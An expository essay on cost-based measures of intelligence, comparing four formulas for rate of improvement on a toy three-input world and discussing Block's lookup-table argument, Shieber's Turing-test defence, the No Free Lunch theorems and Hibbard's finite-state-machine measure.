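# Cost-based measures of intelligence when the tasks include everything

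## What a cost-based measure of intelligence consists of

A cost-based measure of intelligence scores a system (a person, an animal or a program) by how low its costs are when it does tasks, or by how fast those costs fall as it learns. These measures also differ in what they count as a cost and which tasks they include. The broadest measures include every expressible task, meaning every task that a finite text in some fixed language can state in full.

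A task is a problem together with a rule for scoring any response. "Translate this letter" is a problem, and adding a marking scheme makes it a task. A cost is a number that measures either the errors a system makes on a task or the resources it uses, such as time, computation or worked examples, and lower is better. Errors and resources need separate names because many measures use both at once, for example by tracking how errors fall as the learner uses more examples.

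The task distribution is the set of tasks that a measure averages over, with the weight each one gets. Give task $T$ the weight $w_T$, let the weights sum to one, and write $C_T(n)$ for the system's error cost on $T$ after $n$ examples. The system's level of performance, expressed as a cost, is then

$$L(n)=\sum_T w_T\,C_T(n)$$

and its rate of improvement is how much that number falls per unit of experience or resource. Somebody has to pick the weights, and nothing in the definition of cost settles how.

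Level and rate can come apart completely. A pocket calculator does arithmetic almost without error and will be no better at it next year.

### Getting better as the mark of intelligence

The idea that intelligence involves improving is much older than any formula for it. Many of the 70-odd definitions in Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) mention learning. In 1921, the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", which includes something like both rate and level. W. F. Dearborn defined it as the capacity to learn or profit by experience, and H. Woodrow as "The capacity to acquire capacity". A cost-based measure also considers the resources used, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil included these when he defined intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time,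 in achieving goals.

Schank (1991) puts it most bluntly in *Where's the AI?*: "Intelligence means getting better over time." He argued that people call a dog dumb when it fails to improve on its mistakes, and that a system that stays the same whatever happens to it doesn't look very smart either. He accepted that, by this standard, nobody had yet done any AI. He also saw how easily a static system can imitate a clever one. Terry Winograd's language program SHRDLU worked on 31 sentences, and Schank pointed out that a programmer could get the same behaviour in a day by matching 31 strings with 31 responses. That program would be a lookup table, a system that only retrieves a stored response for each input.

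Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has argued for the same idea for three decades. His *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no perfect procedure for the problem it faces, and resources are insufficient when the procedure it has requires more computation than it can perform. On this view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, however impressive, rather than an inability to solve problems.

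*Conceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Singularity* (2018), by Wang and colleagues, supposes that a score $S(t)$ captures everything a system can solve at time $t$, and proposes measuring the system's intelligence by the rate at which the score rises, $S'(t)$. Conventional programs have $S'(t)=0$. Most machine-learning systems improve for a while and then level off, so their rate starts positive and shrinks towards zero. The systems Wang wants to build would keep a constant positive rate. Any of these systems, including the conventional program, could have the highest $S(t)$ at a given moment, but their order by rate stays the same. Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes a related idea, the rate at which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills.

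Wang's definition and formula do not quite match, though. Under the definition, adaptation is an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. A system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience therefore counts as adaptive even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse, but its $S'(t)$ would then be negative. The appeal to IQ is also a little hasty. Wang's *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that IQ began as mental age divided by chronological age, and concludes that it measures learning. But that quotient is an average since birth, and it tracks a rate of learning only because people start life with roughly similar abilities. Wang acknowledges this dependence on similar starting points and rightly concludes that, because computers do not start out alike, nobody can work out a system's rate from its present score without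 also knowing where it began.

Many people reject the premise that intelligence requires learning. *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024) adopts as an axiom that a system that cannot learn is not intelligent. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, offers the counterexample of a language model that reliably answers some class of problems and is then made deterministic, with its parameters frozen. It can no longer learn, but Ng still calls it intelligent in that domain. Ng also counts systems that rely on memorisation as intelligent. A published reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, suggests, more mildly, that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, partly because that is closer to how people use the word about animals and human experts. Legg and Hutter also define intelligence by level of performance, as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments,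 with learning implicit because it helps the agent succeed.

The disagreement is partly about terminology, since Ng and Wang agree that level and rate are distinct quantities but differ over which to call "intelligence". *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) also raises a substantive objection. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so if intelligence were purely a rate, human intelligence would decline with age. That is a decent reason not to treat the rate as the whole meaning of the word, though it doesn't count against measuring the rate.

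### Four formulas for "rate of improvement"

Measuring it requires a formula, and at least four fit the phrase. Those below are reconstructions, written in one notation for comparison, though formulas similar to each have been published. They cover a single task, where $C(n)$ is the error cost after $n$ examples and $N$ is the number of examples in the whole learning period.

(a) The fall per example, measured from the system's own start (higher is better):

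$$a=\frac{C(0)-C(N)}{N}$$

Wang's $S'(t)$ is the most similar measure, but it is an instantaneous rate per unit of time. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (2023) measures improvement per unit of new data or experience. It uses adjustable weights to add up several kinds of improvement, including how much faster the system selects its actions. In the averaged form, the middle of the learning curve cancels out, so only the first and last readings affect the result.

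(b) The cost to reach a standard, counted in examples (lower is better):

$$b=\min\{n : C(n)\le\delta\}$$

Here $\delta$ is the error cost that someone has judged good enough. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, researchers call this measure time to threshold. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) uses the same formula with reward in place of errors. *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025) uses a similar measure, the number of failed attempts before a success, where fewer failures mean more intelligence. A learner that never reaches the standard has no finite score.

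The measure depends heavily on the threshold $\delta$. The survey *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that time to threshold can measure either mastery of a task or generalisation to it, depending on how high $\delta$ is set. Chen describes two students, one who learns quickly up to 90 percent and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster than the first from 90 percent on. The first student wins if the standard is 90 percent, but the second may well win if it is full mastery.

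(c) The total cost over the learning period, counted in errors (lower is better):

$$c=\sum_{n=0}^{N}C(n)$$

The total is roughly the area under the learning curve, which *Contextual Pre-planning* estimates by averaging all the recorded values. Unlike the fall per example, the total depends on when the improvement comes. An error adds to the total until the learner corrects it, so correcting it after the first example lowers every later reading, while correcting it after the last example lowers only one.

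(d) The improvement over an outside baseline, per unit spent (higher is better):

$$d=\frac{B-C(N)}{R}$$

$B$ is the error cost of something other than the system, such as random guessing, and $R$ is the resource the system has used. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) also divides by the resource used, which can be time, computation or samples, but its numerator counts new explanations that do not already follow from what the system knew. It therefore measures gain from the system's own starting point. Comparisons with an outside learner are common in research on transfer, the use of skills from one task on another. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) lists several metrics that compare a learner with earlier training to one that learns the target task from scratch.

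The same survey describes two conventions for counting the time a system spends on tasks. One starts the clock at the target task, while the other also counts the time spent on earlier tasks. This choice affects any measure that includes a resource. Two evaluators who choose differently could observe the same system, agree on every measurement, and still report different values of $d$.

If the resource is simply the number of examples, so that $R=N$, a line of algebra connects the baseline formula to the fall per example:

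$$d=a+\frac{B-C(0)}{N}$$

The system's fall per example equals its gain over the baseline if and only if the system starts at the baseline. The fall is higher than the gain if the system starts worse than the baseline, and lower if it starts better.

### A world with three inputs

A very small world is enough to show how the four scores differ. It has three inputs, and the correct answer to each is yes or no. A task specifies the correct answers to all three inputs, so there are $2\times2\times2=8$ possible tasks. The error cost is the share of inputs that the system gets wrong, which can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

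Suppose the answer key is yes, no, yes. The learner sees one correct answer at a time, in order, and remembers it. It answers "no" to any input it has not yet seen. This default is its prior knowledge, meaning whatever a system holds about a task before its first experience of that task. Prior knowledge can be wrong, as it is here for two of the three inputs.

At the start, the no-guesser answers "no" to all three inputs. It is wrong on the first and third, so $C(0)=2/3$. The first example corrects the first input, and the cost drops to 1/3. The second example changes nothing because "no" was already right for the second input. The third example corrects the last error, so the readings are 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

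Set the standard at no errors ($\delta=0$) and let the baseline be random guessing, which gets half the answers wrong on average ($B=1/2$). Then:

- (a) fall per example: $(2/3-0)/3=2/9$
- (b) cost to reach the standard: 3 examples
- (c) total cost: $2/3+1/3+1/3+0=4/3$
- (d) gain over guessing per example: $(1/2-0)/3=1/6$

These numbers mean little without a comparison, so consider a second learner that is identical except that it answers "yes" to any input it has not seen. On the same key, it starts with one error, on the second input. Its readings are 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0.

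| Score on the key yes, no, yes | No-guesser | Yes-guesser | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fall in error cost per example (higher is better) | 2/9 | 1/9 | No-guesser |
| (b) Examples needed to reach zero errors (lower is better) | 3 | 2 | Yes-guesser |
| (c) Total error cost (lower is better) | 4/3 | 2/3 | Yes-guesser |
| (d) Gain over guessing per example (higher is better) | 1/6 | 1/6 | Tie |

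The yes-guesser never has more errors than the other learner at any reading, and it reaches zero errors sooner. Yet measured by the fall in errors per example, it is only half as intelligent, simply because it started with fewer errors to correct. The learners tie in the last row partly because all three examples are counted for both. If only the examples each learner needed to reach zero errors are counted, the yes-guesser leads by 1/4 to 1/6.

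The two learners are equally clever. They remember equally well and differ only in what they guess before they know the answer, and the key happened to suit one of them. If the key is no, yes, no instead, the two columns swap, so the yes-guesser has the higher fall per example and the no-guesser reaches zero errors first with the lower total. Moving all the weight of a task distribution from one key to the other therefore reverses three of the four rankings. The gain over guessing stays at 1/6 only because both learners end with no errors after the same three examples, which seldom happens with real learners on real tasks. Which of the four scores can the choice of tasks distort, and how?

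## A lookup table that holds every answer

A lookup table that holds the right response to every input of every task gets the same scores whichever answer key an evaluator picks. It makes no errors whether the key is "yes, no, yes" or "no, yes, no", so moving weight from one key to the other changes nothing. If intelligence is defined as low cost, the table looks perfectly intelligent, even though it only retrieves stored answers. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued about such machines since the 1950s, originally as a problem for the Turing test.

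### From the Turing test to Block's machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing declined to define thinking and replaced the question of whether machines can think with a more practical one, whether a machine can hold a typed conversation so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. Six years later, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that someone could in principle design a machine that stores a response to every possible input. With suitable responses, it would pass Turing's test without thinking in the usual sense of the word. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) identifies their objection as apparently the earliest sketch of the lookup-table argument.

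In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used this idea to build a full argument against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that intelligence consists entirely in how a system behaves or would behave. He began by improving his opponents' position.

Block first removes the judge, because judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines, picked out keywords such as "father" and returned stock questions, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like. Block therefore grants the behaviourist a definition of a "sensible" response that doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. He asks only for a capacity to respond sensibly, since a paralysed person, or a clever person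 playing dumb, is still intelligent. Conversational intelligence is then the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks the questioner could have made but didn't.

English has finitely many words and a typist can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. In some of these, one party's contributions are all sensible. A large team with enough time and money could in principle list them, perhaps by writing down what one particular person (Block suggests his Aunt Bertha) would say at each point. The machine takes the questioner's first sentence, finds the conversations on the list that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. When the questioner replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types out the fourth sentence of one of them.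 It continues this way until the hour is up.

Under the improved definition, this machine is intelligent. Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, behaviour can't settle whether a system is intelligent, even if we include how it would have behaved under different questioning. How the system produces the behaviour matters too, a doctrine Block calls psychologism. He would still call Martians intelligent if they behaved like us but processed information quite differently. He insists only that at least one kind of processing, looking up the response in a list, isn't enough for intelligence.

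Block's argument depends heavily on the verdict that his machine has the intelligence of a toaster, yet he admits that he can't say exactly what "richness" of processing it lacks. He compares himself to someone given a definition of life that counts paper clips as alive, who can reject the definition without having a theory of life. That seems fair, but it offers little to a reader who doesn't share his intuition about the machine.

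The argument also applies beyond conversation, and this broader version is the relevant one for measures whose tasks include everything. An intelligent creature could have eyes that register the world as a grid of black and white dots, like a newspaper photograph. Only finitely many such pictures are possible, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. A team could therefore list a response to each sequence, and the list could control a robot.

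### The table's scores

Block's definition doesn't mention costs, but it is easy to restate in terms of them. A system that responds correctly to everything has an error cost of zero on every task before it has seen any examples, so $C(0)=0$ and every later value is also zero.

In the three-input world, if the evaluator specifies which key the lookup table should use, the lookup table, the no-guesser and the yes-guesser get the scores below on the key yes, no, yes. The gain over guessing appears twice because it depends on what the evaluator counts as the resource $R$.

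| Score on the key yes, no, yes | No-guesser | Yes-guesser | Perfect table |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fall in error cost per example (higher is better) | 2/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| (b) Examples needed to reach zero errors (lower is better) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| (c) Total error cost (lower is better) | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| (d) Gain over guessing, per example, with all three examples counted for everyone (higher is better) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
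| (d) Gain over guessing, per attempt, up to the first perfect attempt (higher is better) | 1/8 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

No system can beat the table on (b) or (c), since neither score can go below zero. On (d), the table makes the largest possible gain, all of it at the first attempt. Whether that puts it ahead depends on what the evaluator counts. If the evaluator counts all three examples for every system, the table ties with the learners, because all three systems end with no errors. If the evaluator counts attempts up to the first perfect one, the table wins, because it needs one attempt, while the yes-guesser needs three and the no-guesser four. If the evaluator counts only the examples a system needed, $R$ is zero for the table and the formula is undefined.

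Only (a) penalizes the perfect table, as Wang's $S'(t)$ would, because the table never improves. It scores zero, but so does a table with the wrong response in every entry. The highest possible score on (a), 1/3, goes to a learner that starts wrong on all three inputs and finishes right on all three. So (a) does not rate the perfect table as perfectly intelligent, but for a reason unrelated to lookup.

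A natural repair is to divide improvement by the starting cost, so that a system gets credit for removing whatever errors it had. The wrong-everywhere table still scores 0/1, or zero. The perfect table's score is 0/0, which is undefined, so the repaired definition needs another rule for this case.

A table of all the answers is therefore perfectly intelligent under (b) and (c), and under (d) if the evaluator counts attempts, but not under (a).

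### Naming the task and hiding it

Those scores hold only if the evaluator names the task. The table then needs one entry for each combination of task and input, which is only $8\times3=24$ entries.

Naming a task can reveal its answers. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the key yes, no, yes becomes 101. Eight tasks need eight different labels, and labels of equal length need at least three bits, which is exactly what it takes to list three yes-or-no answers. An evaluator who says "this is task 101" has given the system the answer key, and the system can read the answers off the label without its table. Scrambling the labels doesn't help much, because the system can use its table as a codebook and the label still carries as much information as the answers do. When every possible answer key is a task, a system can perform perfectly on named tasks by decoding their labels.

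Most tasks that people set are not like this. "Find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051" is a short text that determines the answer (83 and 97) without stating it, so somebody has to work it out. A system with a lookup table doesn't have to do that work during the test.

Now suppose that the evaluator hides the task and reveals the correct answers only one at a time, as in the learners' world. The keys "yes, no, yes" and "yes, no, no" are identical for the first two examples, so whatever a table returns for the third input will be wrong on one of them. No table can therefore have zero cost on all eight tasks from the start. Neither can any other system, because the first two answers don't distinguish the two keys.

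It doesn't get rid of tables, though. Block's machine looks up the whole conversation so far, not just the latest sentence, and a table can do the same here. It needs one entry for each combination of the examples seen so far and the input to be answered. With the examples in a fixed order, there is one possible history before any example, two after one example, four after two and eight after three. That makes 15 histories, and with three inputs each, 45 entries. If each entry holds the answer the no-guesser would have given, the table's readings match the no-guesser's on every key, and so does its score on (a). In Block's version, a questioner could spend half the hour teaching the machine an invented card game, and its play would improve, because the programmers had listed sensible responses to that lesson along with all the others.

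So even a pure lookup table can have a high rate of improvement. Formula (a) gives zero to a table that ignores what came before, but full credit to one that stores a response for every possible history. Wang's definition and his formula give different results here too. The second table may well lack knowledge of the hidden task, but it is never short of resources, so it fails the definition even though it scores well on the formula.

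### Nobody could build it

The tables quickly become unmanageably large. With $n$ yes-or-no inputs there are $2^n$ possible keys, so a table for named tasks needs $n\times2^n$ entries. Ten inputs require 10,240 entries, which a computer can store easily, but a hundred inputs require about $1.3\times10^{32}$.

A table for conversation would be far larger. Block cites an estimate of around $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are $(10^{15})^{100}=10^{1500}$ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Storing them as a tree, so that conversations with the same opening share it, saves an enormous amount of space, but the tree still grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

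Block replies that none of this matters to a definition. To say that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly is to claim what intelligence is, and one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute that claim. He also suggests that the machine might be physically possible after all, if matter somewhere in the universe can be divided without end and so store any amount of text in a space the size of a head. Shieber rejects this suggestion because, he says, current physics limits the information a region can hold according to its surface area, however finely matter divides. He still accepts Block's main reply, which doesn't depend on the suggestion, and agrees that passing the Turing test isn't logically sufficient for intelligence.

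Shieber defends the test as a practical instrument, and his defence has two parts. The first is statistical. Suppose a judge tries $k$ conversations, drawn at random from all the possible ones, and the machine responds sensibly in more than three quarters of them. The machine might still be unable to handle even half of all possible conversations and have happened to get easy ones. Shieber calculates that the probability of being fooled in this way is below $e^{-k/16}$, which is about 1 in 500 after 100 conversations and about 1 in $10^{27}$ after 1,000. A modest sample is therefore strong evidence of how the machine would handle the conversations the judge didn't try.

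The second part is about storage. A machine that has memorised its responses needs room for at least half of those unasked questions as well, and their number doubles with each extra bit of conversation. Shieber sets a deliberately generous upper limit of $10^{200}$ bits on the storage capacity of the universe. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the number of possible texts passes that limit at around 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech at normal speed. Even if the true capacity were a thousand orders of magnitude larger, 800 words would be enough to exceed it. Shieber's preferred estimate of the capacity is lower, at about $10^{120}$ bits. In the yes-or-no world, a table for named tasks with one bit per entry exceeds that at around 390 inputs, the length of a long questionnaire.

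The formula's weak point is its assumption that the judge draws evenly from all possible conversations. Shieber notes that a judge who adapts the questions to earlier responses may need even fewer of them. This is true of a determined judge, but ordinary questioners keep to a few familiar topics, and a builder who can guess the topics can store responses to those alone. Schank's 31 sentences are an example, as is what Shieber calls the "cooked demo", in which the questioner sticks to subjects the machine can handle and the transcript looks convincing to everyone else. The 140-word figure holds only if the questions can be about anything. According to Shieber, passing rules out memorisation but leaves open whether some other unintelligent machine could succeed.

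The size objection therefore helps defend a practical test, but not a definition that covers every possible system, because a table too large for anyone to build still has $C(0)=0$ under that definition. The objection doesn't apply at all in the three-input world, where the table is small enough to write out by hand.

### Whoever filled it in did the thinking

Block himself says that all the intelligence his machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. If the machine makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it and typed it in. He compares this to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but we can't learn anything about his own ability from those moves.

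Block distinguishes designing a machine from writing its responses. Programmers who give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems don't know what it will come up with, and the results are the machine's own, much as a child's ideas don't belong to her parents. Block uses this distinction to answer the objection that his argument would let people claim credit for whatever any computer program does, since people design every program.

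A defender of cost-based measures can use the same idea to argue that the table's cost seems low only because it leaves out the work the team did before the test began. On this view, an evaluator should find out who filled in the table and treat the built-in answers as prior knowledge. This is sound advice for testing real systems, because any sizable real table has an author, or at least a source, that an evaluator can ask about.

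It doesn't rescue the definition, because a table needn't have an author. Block points out in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Such an accident is wildly improbable for a conversation table, but merely unlikely for the small world. If a coin toss decided each of the 24 entries, the chance of getting every one right would be 1 in $2^{24}$, or about 1 in 17 million. The lucky table would score the same as one that an expert filled in, but there would be no earlier thinking to count. Block concludes that the problem is how little processing the machine does, regardless of where its entries came from.

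### Efficiency was always part of it

The philosopher Daniel Dennett put a better objection to Block in 1978. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had written that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. On this view, people in AI had always meant that an intelligent machine must produce sensible responses without that explosion, and Block's machine obviously doesn't meet that requirement.

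Unlike the other two, this objection does address the definition, by changing it. Block first replies that the change concedes his point. A limit on how a system gets its responses is a condition on its internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has stopped being a behaviourist. He is right, and the same applies to cost-based measures. Two systems can give the same response to every input while one uses a trillion times the storage of the other. A measure that penalizes storage will score them differently, so it doesn't measure behaviour alone.

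His second reply is a dilemma. If the new condition only requires a system to postpone the explosion for long enough to be useful, a lookup machine might meet it in a short test. If it requires a system to avoid the explosion altogether, people may fail too, since human thinking might also work only because our problems are small. This is a decent argument against a pass-or-fail condition, but it is much weaker against a cost measure, which doesn't have to decide where postponing ends and avoiding begins. Someone still has to decide how much each table entry adds to the cost, but the table's total then rises as the tasks get longer, and so does a person's, at whatever rate that turns out to be.

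Block also calls the condition ad hoc, a fix for one counterexample that will need another fix for the next. Shieber disagrees. He observes that looking something up in Block's table takes little time but storing the table takes an enormous amount of space, so the condition is a precise way of requiring that the system has not memorised its responses. That is a reasonable requirement for a definition of intelligence, even without Block's counterexample.

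Block's next counterexample is a computer that simulates a person by calculating the path of every particle in her body. It needs no giant list, and it can run for a year on the same equipment it uses for an hour, because it solves the same equations repeatedly. Block thinks this machine is arguably unintelligent too, as are machines that simulate a person's neurons or psychology. Far fewer people will agree with him here than about the table, and Shieber reports that Block later said his claim about simulating a person's psychology went too far. Counting storage would barely lower the particle simulator's score. Counting computation would lower it greatly, but a low score still implies some intelligence, and Block claimed that the machine has none.

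## Every possible task given equal weight

Someone has to choose the tasks and their weights, whether or not the evaluator counts storage as a cost. Giving every possible task the same weight makes every learner with a good memory improve at the same rate, even though it looks like the fairest choice because it favours no task. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved the best-known result of this kind, that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert had already proved similar theorems about learning from examples, and the simplest case is easy to check by hand in the three-input world.

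### Eight tasks, one average

As before, the evaluator hides the answer key and reveals the correct answers in order, but now each of the eight possible keys has a weight of 1/8. The learner stores each revealed answer and returns it correctly from then on, and it can use any rule to guess the rest.

Take an input the learner hasn't seen. The keys that fit everything it has seen so far come in pairs that differ only on this input, so whatever it guesses is wrong for exactly one key in each pair. This holds for every history, so any rule is wrong on an unseen input in four of the eight tasks. After $n$ examples there are $3-n$ unseen inputs, and the average error cost is

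$$\bar C(n)=\frac{3-n}{3}\times\frac12$$

The learner's rule doesn't appear in the formula. The average runs 1/2, 1/3, 1/6, 0 for everyone, falling by 1/6 with each example.

Two learners with opposite habits show how this evens out. Both start by guessing "no" for every answer. After each example, the repeater guesses that all remaining answers will match the one it just saw, while the contrarian guesses that they will all be the opposite.

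| Answer key | Repeater: errors after 0, 1, 2, 3 examples | Contrarian: errors after 0, 1, 2, 3 examples |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 1, 0 |
| no, no, yes | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| no, yes, no | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| no, yes, yes | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 1, 0 |
| yes, no, no | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| yes, no, yes | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
| yes, yes, no | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 |
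| yes, yes, yes | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| All eight keys | 12, 8, 4, 0 | 12, 8, 4, 0 |

Dividing the last row by 24 (eight keys with three inputs each) gives the averages above. The repeater makes three fewer errors than the contrarian on each of the two keys whose answers are all the same. The contrarian makes one fewer on each of the other six, so their totals are equal.

The rate of improvement does change with how much a learner stores. A learner that keeps only $k$ of the three answers ends with an average cost of $1/2-k/6$, so its cost falls by an average of $k/18$ per example. This rate is zero if the learner stores none of the answers and 1/6, the highest average any system can reach, if it stores all three. At equal weight, then, the rate is proportional to the number of stored answers. It measures memory and not generalization, which is the ability to get unseen inputs right.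 A lookup table that starts empty, copies in each answer as it arrives and tosses a coin for the rest does as well as any possible learner.

With equal weight, the learners also tie on total cost, which averages 1, and on gain over guessing, which averages 1/6 per example. They differ on the cost to reach a standard. The contrarian needs an average of 1.625 examples to reach its first reading with no errors, while the repeater needs 2.125. The contrarian needs fewer because it drops guesses that were right and so tries more of the keys, and the count ends the first time it happens to hit the correct one. If the evaluator also requires the learner to stay free of errors afterwards, the repeater still needs 2.125 examples but the contrarian needs 2.5. Neither ranking reflects any skill at predicting unseen answers.

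An evaluator can also remove memory from the score by testing a learner only on inputs outside its training examples. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that his theorems use this kind of score because the ability to reproduce training examples is usually not of interest. In the three-input world, this method gives every learner an average cost of 1/2 for as long as any unseen inputs remain, so no learner improves.

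Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an everyday version in which someone predicts each morning whether the porridge will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 prediction rules. Each rule makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three, and three errors in one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that most learning theory grades a learner on all inputs, including those it has already seen, so Wolpert's scoring on unseen inputs alone is also a choice.

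### What Wolpert and Macready assumed

The 1997 theorem is about search, for example looking for the cheapest delivery route. A problem $f$ gives each of finitely many options one of finitely many cost values, so the number of possible problems is finite too. At each step, the search algorithm looks at the options it has tried and what they cost, and picks one it hasn't tried. After $m$ steps, some performance measure $\Phi$ scores the costs it has found, perhaps by taking the lowest. For any two algorithms $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$,

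$$\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi\mid f,m,\mathcal A)=\sum_f \mathbb{E}(\Phi\mid f,m,\mathcal B)$$

where the sum covers every possible problem and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected score. The reason is the same as in the three-input world. When all problems have equal weight, the costs of the tried options carry no information about the untried ones.

Averaged over all possible problems, hill climbing, which keeps moving to the best neighbouring option, is no better at finding a peak than hill descending, which keeps moving to the worst. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must lose to it on the others by the same total amount. Wolpert also gives the example of cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several learning methods on held-back examples and uses the one that predicts best. Over all possible problems, a researcher who uses the one that predicts worst does just as well.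 Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct problems where choosing the worst predictor wins, and hard to imagine a scientist preferring to do so.

The theorem has limits that matter for cost-based measures. It counts only the distinct options an algorithm tries, so returning to an old one adds nothing to the count. It also ignores running time, so two algorithms that tie under the theorem could still differ enormously in how long they take to run.

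Equal weight is sufficient for the theorem but not necessary. Wolpert and Macready show that the tie survives if each option's cost is drawn independently from the same lopsided distribution. A tie in guessing answers requires more symmetry. If each answer in the three-input world had a 90 percent chance of being "yes", the yes-guesser would be wrong on a tenth of unseen inputs and the no-guesser on nine tenths. Neither would learn anything from the examples about the remaining answers, but the no-guesser's errors would fall nine times as much per example because it starts with nine times as many.

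### A world where nothing can be learned

The usual complaint about these theorems is that equal weight isn't neutral. Rao and colleagues argued in 1995, in a passage quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, that equal weight describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". If every completion of the answer key is equally likely whatever the learner has seen, no learner does better than another at completing it.

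Wolpert replies that he uses equal weight as a tool for comparing algorithms and never advocated it as a description of the world. But he has also argued that anyone who trusts a particular algorithm must first show that the real distribution of problems suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place because, in their view, Wolpert gives no good reason for equal weight, or for supposing that problems come from any fixed distribution.

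A weaker claim, which needs no weights, is that every rule that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. In the porridge example, for each rule there is one history in which it is wrong every day, and a rule that always predicts that history would be right every day. Gordon Belot has proved results of this kind for endless sequences of yes-or-no outcomes.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right that the equal-weight theorems tell us little about real learning methods. But their point doesn't help defend a definition of intelligence as average improvement over all tasks, equally weighted. That definition assumes a random universe, so someone who chooses it can't then object that the assumption is unrealistic.

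### Hibbard's finite state machines

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that a formal measure of intelligence can fail in this way. He started with Legg and Hutter's measure, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight, and replaced the environments with finite state machines. Such a machine has a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the agent's action together determine its next state, what the agent observes, and a reward between 0 and 1. Hibbard thought finite machines matched physics better because, by one estimate, the universe holds no more than $10^{90}$ bits.

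He sets a smallest and a largest number of states, gives each size a weight, and divides that weight equally among all the machines of that size. The intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is then

$$V^\pi=\sum_f W(f)\,V^\pi_f$$

where $W(f)$ is the weight of machine $f$ and $V^\pi_f$ is the agent's expected reward from it, itself a weighted average over a limited number of time steps.

So far, agents can still differ in average reward. One example is the set of machines with a single state and two actions, where each action always gives a reward of 0 or always gives a reward of 1. There are four such machines. Averaged over all four, an agent that repeats a rewarded action and switches after a 0 earns 1/2 at the first step and 3/4 at every later step, while an agent that always takes the same action earns 1/2 at every step.

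Hibbard then adds a condition that no machine may ever return to a state it has left. Under this condition he proves that every agent gets the same score, the plain average of the possible rewards:

$$V^\pi=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R} r$$

Here $R$ is the set of possible rewards. If they are 0, 1/2 and 1, a genius and a random-number generator both score 1/2.

The proof takes any state and action and pairs up machines that differ only in the reward they give for that action in that state. The agent can be in that state only once, and its experience of the two machines is the same until then, so it is equally likely to take the action in either. The pairing works for any two rewards, so at every time step each reward comes up equally often across the machines, whatever the agent does.

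The condition removes the advantage of remembering what worked, much as grading only unseen inputs does in the three-input world. Hibbard concedes that it may seem artificial but argues that the physical universe satisfies it, because some irreversible process is always under way somewhere. That may be true of the universe as a whole, but it is a poor guide to the situations an agent faces. A kitchen never returns to exactly the same physical state, yet making breakfast there yesterday is good practice for making it today. Hibbard himself observes that people learn to predict the world by recognising that a situation resembles earlier ones.

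His alternative measure is designed to build in that resemblance. Its environments are programs written in an ordinary programming language, with fixed memory and no recursion, so they remain finite state machines. An upper limit on program length keeps the number of environments finite, and a lower limit stops any one very short program from dominating the score. Actions and observations are numbers because short programs that do arithmetic tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so an agent can use the output for 10 to predict the output for 11.

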